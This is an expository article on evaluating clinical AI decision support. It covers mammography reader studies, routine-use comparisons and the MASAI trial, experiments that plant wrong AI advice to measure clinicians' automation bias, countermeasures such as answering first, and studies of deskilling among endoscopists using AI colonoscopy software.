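In a reader study, several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the tool. The standard form is the multi-reader, multi-case study, which usually has a crossover design. Half of the radiologists first read all the cases with the tool, and the other half read them without it. After a gap of several weeks, meant to let them forget the images, the groups swap. This design lets researchers compare each radiologist's performance with and without the tool, and it spreads any benefit from seeing a case twice equally across both conditions.

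Not every study balances the order in which readers work with and without the AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), readers had six weeks between sessions, but all of them worked without the AI first, so anything they remembered would have helped them in the AI session.

The radiologist typically scores each case for how suspicious it looks, and the investigators use the scores to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of cancers the radiologist would recall against the share of healthy women she would recall, as her threshold for recalling drops. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three cancers score 9, 7 and 4, and four healthy cases score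 6, 3, 2 and 1. The cancer scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92.

The AUC separates radiologists' skill from their willingness to recall women, whereas detection rates reflect both. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers screening had missed. With the software, they caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. If suspicion scores follow two normal curves of equal spread, a common assumption, the AUC is about 0.64 both with and without the software. The software had made the radiologists more willing to recall women, with or without cancer, but hardly any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

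The readers and the cases are both samples, and the result has to hold for radiologists and women outside the study. With $J$ readers and $N$ cases, the variance of the measured benefit is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{JN}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ measures how much the benefit differs between readers, and $\sigma_C^2$ how much it differs between cases. The last term covers effects specific to a reader and a case together, such as a reader finding one kind of image hard, along with ordinary inconsistency. Ten radiologists reading 200 cases produce 2,000 readings in each condition. But if those ten happen to work unusually well with the tool, the study will overestimate its benefit, and adding cases will not correct this. Adding readers will not help either if the 200 cases happen to suit the software.

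Manufacturers still rely on reader studies. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of device records, lists a study involving 14 radiologists and 240 cases for MammoScreen, a newer AI product. According to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, US rules for mammography detection software now require results showing that a device improves readers' performance.

### The warning inside an average

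Only some reader studies of the older software predicted a benefit. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, rose with the software from 81.1% to 84.3% among breast specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% among trainees. A 2006 reader study by Taplin and colleagues found almost no overall change. According to Patient Care Online, radiologists identified 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year when they read without the software and 62% with it.

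That average concealed automation bias. Where the software had marked the cancer, the radiologists caught 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. Where the software had left a visible cancer unmarked, they caught 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. A single AUC for all the cases would have hidden this drop, but the investigators separated the cases by whether the tool was right.

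### What large studies of routine use found

Insurance payments drove the adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) more than reader studies did. Fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms involved CAD in 2001 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

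In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of routine use. They followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, and linked 429,345 mammograms to cancer registries. Seven facilities adopted CAD in that period, so the researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and with those of the 36 that never adopted it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be chance, because the facilities saw only 156 cancers while using the software. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

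*Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a US National Institutes of Health press release on the study, reports that with computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had a biopsy. The researchers estimated that 156 women were recalled unnecessarily for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD.

Other researchers disputed the result. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes work by Gromet in which CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. The Fenton study also had weaknesses, since its radiologists were new to the software and worked from film. A 2011 follow-up again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

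Lehman and colleagues addressed the objections about film and inexperience. They used 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 in both groups. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. By then CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

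The finding most relevant to judgement comes from 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. The odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). One would expect this pattern if radiologists relaxed when the software marked nothing, as in the Taplin study. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis and the software was not randomly assigned. Clinics may have used it on harder cases. The comparison also includes only 45,990 mammograms read without CAD, which would contain about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate.

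### Why results from the reading room may not transfer

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic sees, because at five cancers per 1,000 women a set of 240 cases would contain only about one. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues made half of their cases cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes ordinary screening as a week spent on hundreds of images that are nearly all normal. The AUC does not depend mathematically on the proportion of cancers, but radiologists may behave differently when it is so much higher than in ordinary screening.

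Enrichment also changes how much weight the advice deserves. In the 120-case study with 19 radiologists, about one mark in 20 lay on a cancer. In routine screening, according to NIH, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for each true one. A mark was roughly a hundred times more likely to be right in the test than in the clinic. Radiologists who trusted the marks as much in the clinic as in the test would recall too many women, while those who learned to ignore them would gain nothing from them. These two stages of adaptation may explain why recalls increased in the study by Fenton and colleagues but were unaffected in the later one, though neither study recorded what radiologists thought of the marks.

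In a reader study, a missed cancer harms nobody and a false alarm doesn't lead to a biopsy. Radiologists who know they will be scored may also concentrate harder than usual. The increase from 13.3% to 16.6% in the Second Look study suggests that study conditions can have a larger effect than the one being tested, although it doesn't show which feature of the study caused the increase.

Habits may also change after approval. Second Look's instructions told radiologists to complete their own reading before consulting a paper printout of the marks, but a radiologist in a hurry could look at the printout first. Later products dropped the unaided first reading. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for one detection product describes it as intended for use concurrently with the reading, a way of working that a two-stage test does not reproduce.

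### When the rating is wrong on purpose

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when an AI system gives them a wrong answer. The AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 27 readers assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. The AI suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

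When the suggestion was right, readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

These percentages correspond to $r$ and $s$, accuracy after right and after wrong advice. If the AI were rarely wrong, overall accuracy would hide the difference between the groups. If $r$ is 80% for everyone and the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the main set, inexperienced readers get 62% of all cases right and very experienced readers get 70%. With $r$ still at 80% but the AI wrong in 2% of cases, they get 78.8% and 79.3% right.

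The experiment probably overstates the danger in some respects. A reader can choose the wrong category without missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Every reader saw the suggestion from the start, so the researchers could not calculate relative self-reliance. Sánchez's review concludes that the available studies do not establish how large or lasting such harms are.

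The later study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Less experienced readers were more affected, as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but with only nine readers this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

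### MASAI: a trial that supported deployment

In a 2015 commentary that MDedge reported, Fenton argued against broad investment in new medical technology until large assessments prove its real-world effectiveness. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is such an assessment, of a newer generation of software. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

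*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. Sánchez reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, while their reading workload fell by 44%.

Higher detection alone would not show that radiologists were missing fewer dangerous cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).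 The investigators had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of 1.18 falls just inside that margin, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. It did not show a reduction, because the confidence interval includes 1.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Unlike the older software, the AI increased detection without adding many false alarms. However, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Some may be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found later, at a worse stage, and some may be harmless ones that never needed treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization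 on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

For a health service deciding whether to deploy this arrangement, MASAI is much better evidence than any reader study. The radiologists' decisions affected real patients, cancer occurred at its natural rate, and radiologists worked with the AI for more than a year. But the trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so the benefit could have come from sending risky cases to two readers, from the marks on the images, or from radiologists paying closer attention when they saw a high risk score. A radiologist who accepted every negative result from a very good AI could also have contributed to the good result.

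### What each design could see of judgement

| Design | What it could show about judgement | What it left unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Marks compared with missed cancers (Second Look) | Nothing, as no radiologist saw the marks | Whether anyone would act on a correct mark |
| Decision before and after the marks (Second Look, the Texas centre) | Which decisions radiologists changed | Whether expecting the marks altered the first decision |
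| Reader study with cases separated by the tool's accuracy (Taplin) | Whether readers missed more when the tool was silent | Whether they would do so at a clinic's cancer rate |
| Deliberately wrong ratings (Dratsch) | How often readers recovered from bad advice | What they would have decided alone |
| Comparison of routine use (Fenton, Lehman) | Whether final decisions improved in practice | Which errors the advice had caused |
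| Randomised trial (MASAI) | Whether people and AI together missed more cancers | How radiologists treated wrong advice |

Using the two-stage protocol in a random sample of examinations would let a trial like MASAI measure some of what MASAI did not. The sample would still provide little information about cancers that the AI misses. At MASAI's rates, 10,000 women would include about 80 with cancer, and a good AI would miss only a minority of those, too few to estimate precisely how often radiologists catch them.

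## Trials that plant errors in the AI's advice

A good tool makes too few errors to test whether users catch them, so testers insert wrong advice on purpose. They need roughly 100 decisions on wrong advice to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of errors that users catch. If the tool errs in 2% of cases, getting those 100 takes 5,000 decisions, which at 12 minutes per case is 1,000 hours of clinicians' time. If testers make half the advice wrong, it takes 200 decisions and 40 hours.

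Planting errors allows a fairer comparison of people's answers after right and wrong advice, because a tool's own errors often fall on cases that people get wrong unaided. With planted errors, testers can give one group right advice on a case and another group wrong advice on the same case, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the advice or from chance.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows that a tool's own errors can mislead testers, because doctors may make the same errors without seeing its advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Software produced diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the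 time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Without the consultations in which suggestions were hidden, a tester might have blamed the software for all of the shared errors. The 17-point gap could be chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). One author is affiliated with the software's maker.

### Wrong advice from ChatGPT: the trial in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to unaltered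 recommendations and 22 to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The investigators presented the cases in random order so that physicians would not detect a pattern. The scoring rules appear in an earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Physicians listed three likely diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to awarded points for each part, so physicians earned credit for sound reasoning as well as for the right answer.

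| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Likeliest diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point average loss understates the effect of a single error, because it includes the three cases in which both groups had correct recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors harmed only those who did, they lost about 40 points on the flawed cases. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a wrong recommendation harms a physician who reads it much more than the 14-point average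 indicates.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the twenty hours of training helped, though the training clearly didn't make physicians immune to flawed advice. Because the physicians recorded no answer before consulting ChatGPT, the researchers could not calculate relative self-reliance.

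### Who else follows wrong advice, and who resists it

Earlier experiments had found similar harm with other kinds of AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which 457 clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, by 11.3 percentage points, when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Explaining the AI's output with images made no significant difference to this harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice, so a tester who wants to attribute an effect to automation needs a group that receives the same errors from a supposed human colleague.

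Clinicians accepted wrong AI advice half the time in a study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%), showing both over-reliance and under-reliance. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the acceptance rates among actual answers were probably slightly higher for both wrong and correct advice. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, so many evidently accepted advice they doubted.

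Physicians did much better in a dermatology experiment with nearly 800 participants, published in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that a language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied the wrong answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

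This result is compatible with the one from Pakistan. The dermatology participants could compare the advice with a picture, whereas Qazi and colleagues designed their errors to be subtle. Physicians may resist wrong advice on one task and follow it on another, so a developer can't cite the dermatology result as evidence that doctors will catch a different tool's mistakes.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, also reported no sign of automation bias. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of physicians who had not, and it did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's text directly. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because careful physicians would write much the same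 notes as uncritical ones if the chatbot was usually right.

### Which errors to plant

Planted errors should be ones that users know enough to detect. They also shouldn't be so obvious that everybody spots them, because such errors give little indication of how users will handle the tool's ordinary mistakes. Testers can screen for errors that are too subtle or too obvious by first giving the flawed advice to a few clinicians who know that it contains errors. If these clinicians can't find an error, it is too subtle to count against an ordinary user. The best source of errors is the tool's own past mistakes, since invented errors may lack whatever makes real ones persuasive.

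When the tool is a language model, the tester must also decide whether to plant errors in the diagnosis, the reasoning or both. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, with the model's own errors left in. The table shows the share of cases in which the radiologist's answer matched the model's first-choice diagnosis.

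| Format of the advice | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

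Radiologists responded much more to a wrong diagnosis than to a wrong explanation. When the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, flaws in that reasoning did not make them less likely to agree with a correct diagnosis. They may have ignored the reasoning, or recognised the right answer despite it. A test that corrupts only the final answer can't distinguish between these two possibilities. It also can't show whether users would notice that correct advice was based on an invented finding, which matters when the same finding also guides treatment.

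The ranked list seems the most dangerous format, but the model made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been easier for participants to make too. Step-by-step advice raised participants' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI, but the model was also more accurate in that format. When the researchers considered only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step advice had no significant advantage. Testers can avoid this problem by planting the same wrong diagnosis in every format.

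Testers can also vary the citations that accompany the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a citation supported the model's answer, relative AI reliance was 77% and relative self-reliance was 35%. Without a supporting citation, they were 34% and 92%. The two measures add up to 1.12 with support and 1.26 without it, and a person who switches at random would score 1. Physicians therefore switched to the model's answer much more often when a citation supported it, but were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. A tester who planted only errors without supporting citations would conclude that physicians almost always resist bad advice.

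The planted errors described so far are errors of commission, in which the tool asserts something false. Errors of omission, in which it leaves out something true, need separate test cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withholds its less reliable predictions and tells clinicians to decide for themselves. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice but made clinicians miss more conditions. The researchers suggest that clinicians may read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition is absent, much as the mammography readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as reassurance. To test a tool that summarises patient records, testers could add one false allergy to some summaries and delete a real one from others, then report separately how often clinicians catch each kind of error.

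When to introduce errors is harder to settle, because existing trials fix or randomise their order without comparing alternatives. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which Sánchez explains was to establish the system's credibility. That sequence imitates a good tool that starts to fail. Choudhury and colleagues began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. An error in the first few cases mainly tests the user's initial caution, and one after an hour of good advice tests whether that caution has lapsed.

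Planted errors scattered through a trial resemble a tool's ordinary mistakes, whereas a cluster of errors resembles the effect of a fault, such as a badly calibrated scanner. When errors are clustered, the user needs to notice that the tool has broken and stop using it, so the natural measure is how many wrong recommendations she accepts before she reports a problem.

### Does an unnatural error rate spoil the result?

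The advice given to the flawed group in Pakistan was wrong half the time, and nobody would deploy a tool with that error rate. Users who notice so many errors may check the advice more carefully than usual, but they may also stop reading it or click through carelessly. In each case, the share of errors they catch in the test would poorly predict their behaviour at work.

Frequent errors evidently don't always make users suspicious. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and deducted ten points for each wrong decision. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, but participants accepted half of the wrong ones. Their trust fell by only about half a point on the seven-point scale over the session, and in one of the two case series it didn't fall at all. This weakens the claim that planted errors always make users look better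 than they are, but it doesn't establish the opposite, because the participants came from a paid online panel and may have taken less care than they would with patients.

Testers can also lower the rate without losing precision, by spreading the errors over more people. Decisions by the same person resemble each other, so five errors shown to one physician provide less information than one error shown to each of five. If each of $k$ people meets $m$ errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's decisions, the number of independent decisions is effectively

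$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2. If 20 physicians each meet five errors, their 100 decisions on those errors carry about as much information as 56 independent ones. With 100 physicians who meet one error each, all 100 decisions are independent. Placing that one error among 20 cases gives an error rate of 5%, which is plausible for a real product. This design requires 2,000 decisions in total, and its result describes the group but provides almost no information about any individual.

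If few users are available, testers can run longer sessions instead and compare how often users catch their first planted error with how often they catch later ones. If users catch 35% of first errors and 55% of later ones, they have probably become suspicious during the test, and 35% is the safer forecast for real use. Informed consent limits this method, because participants who have read that some advice may be wrong are already on guard when they meet the first error.

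The most direct check is to randomly assign users to different error rates, say 5%, 15% and 30%, and give every group a few identical cases with the same wrong advice at the same points in the session. Any difference in how often the groups catch those errors must then come from the surrounding errors or from chance. The trial in Pakistan allows part of this comparison, since one group saw planted errors in three of its six cases and the other saw none. If the group that saw errors scored lower on the three cases with correct advice, that would suggest the errors had made physicians distrust good recommendations. The headline scores combine all six cases, so they can't show whether this happened.

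### Countermeasures, and what they cost

Asking users to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation is the countermeasure with the most direct support. Columbia DBMI reports that in the dermatology experiment, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation.

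Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found less benefit from answering first. They assigned 70 American clinicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards 82%, a difference that could be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so deferring to it was usually the right choice. Even so, in 8% of cases, clinicians who answered first scored lower on final diagnoses and next steps after consulting the AI.

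The two studies fit together if committing first makes people more resistant to all advice, good or bad. It then raises $s$, accuracy after wrong advice, and lowers $r$, accuracy after right advice. With an error rate of $e$, overall accuracy improves only if

$$e\,\Delta s > (1-e)\,\Delta r$$

where $\Delta s$ is the gain and $\Delta r$ the loss. If answering first adds 20 points after wrong advice and costs 2 points after right advice, it pays when the tool errs in more than about 9% of cases. A hospital with a better tool might still require it, to keep physicians able to notice when the tool deteriorates, but it should expect to pay for that in accuracy.

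The order can affect the AI as well. Clinicians in Everett's second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the system before it replied. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on a repetition of her own opinion. To avoid this, developers can have the model complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

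Delaying the advice differs from requiring users to answer first, because they can wait out a delay without forming an answer. Everett and colleagues did not test a delay alone. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they arrived before the physicians had formed a first hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards, so a delay could lose much of the benefit of good advice.

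*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested the effect of showing physicians the uncertainty in an AI's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

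The traffic light may be less useful outside the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models weren't especially likely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green when the physician most needs a warning. The overall score also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can't show whether physicians checked the flagged cases themselves or just followed the light. To find out, testers could plant errors in the warnings too, with some green lights on wrong advice and some red lights on right advice.

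Simple warnings take less effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested in three experiments whether such warnings would reduce a biased AI's influence on people's decisions, and reports that they did. The participants classified invented tissue samples for invented syndromes, so they had no professional knowledge that could help them resist the AI or lead them to overrule it wrongly. A warning could affect an experienced pathologist differently.

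## Colonoscopy: skill after months of assistance

A doctor who catches most planted errors in an afternoon trial may catch fewer after a year with the tool, if she has stopped practising the work it does for her. The most discussed clinical evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is her adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma.

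### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists kept working without it on some days. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

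The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before AI assistance was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The detection rate fell at all four centres.

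The adenoma detection rate fell much further for some endoscopists than for others. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, with the five women accounting for about 26 of them. The average drop therefore depends heavily on five people. Most endoscopists did too few procedures for a reliable individual comparison.

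### Why the cause is still in dispute

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the extra work alone could have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. The figures may exaggerate the extra work, because they exclude screening colonoscopies, some of which were replaced by those of the new patients. The study had no records of withdrawal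 time, which endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera back. These would have helped to show whether the doctors were hurrying, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the omission important.

The later group of patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex only changed the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69, so those differences don't explain the fall. Unrecorded differences might explain it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

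The endoscopists' detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. This is consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that endoscopists in earlier randomised trials had already lost skill through exposure to AI, which made unaided colonoscopy look worse and AI look better. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

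The two periods covered different months, and Sánchez lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends among the possible causes. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly drift in so short a time. For the same reason, Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years of practice could lose skill in three months, and he suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe one such change as "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists search less for growths because the software does so reliably, and may attend more to other parts of the examination. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but a reminder might correct a habit, whereas lost skill requires retraining.

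Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they started highest, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Centres that happen to have an unusually good quarter tend to return to normal in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. This could explain why rates fell most at the centres that started highest, but it could explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had an unusually good autumn.

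*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a weaker objection, that real skill loss should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, and that neither fell significantly. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, though the estimate is less precise. Advanced adenomas were so rare, at roughly 50 before and 40 after, that the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth.

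A comparison with centres that had not adopted AI would have removed much of this uncertainty, because they would have gone through the same winter and the same suspension of screening. Fenton's mammography study included 36 such facilities, but all four Polish centres adopted the software within three weeks of each other. Where every centre will eventually get a tool, researchers can randomise the order of adoption and use the late adopters as the comparison group. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

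### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

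| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

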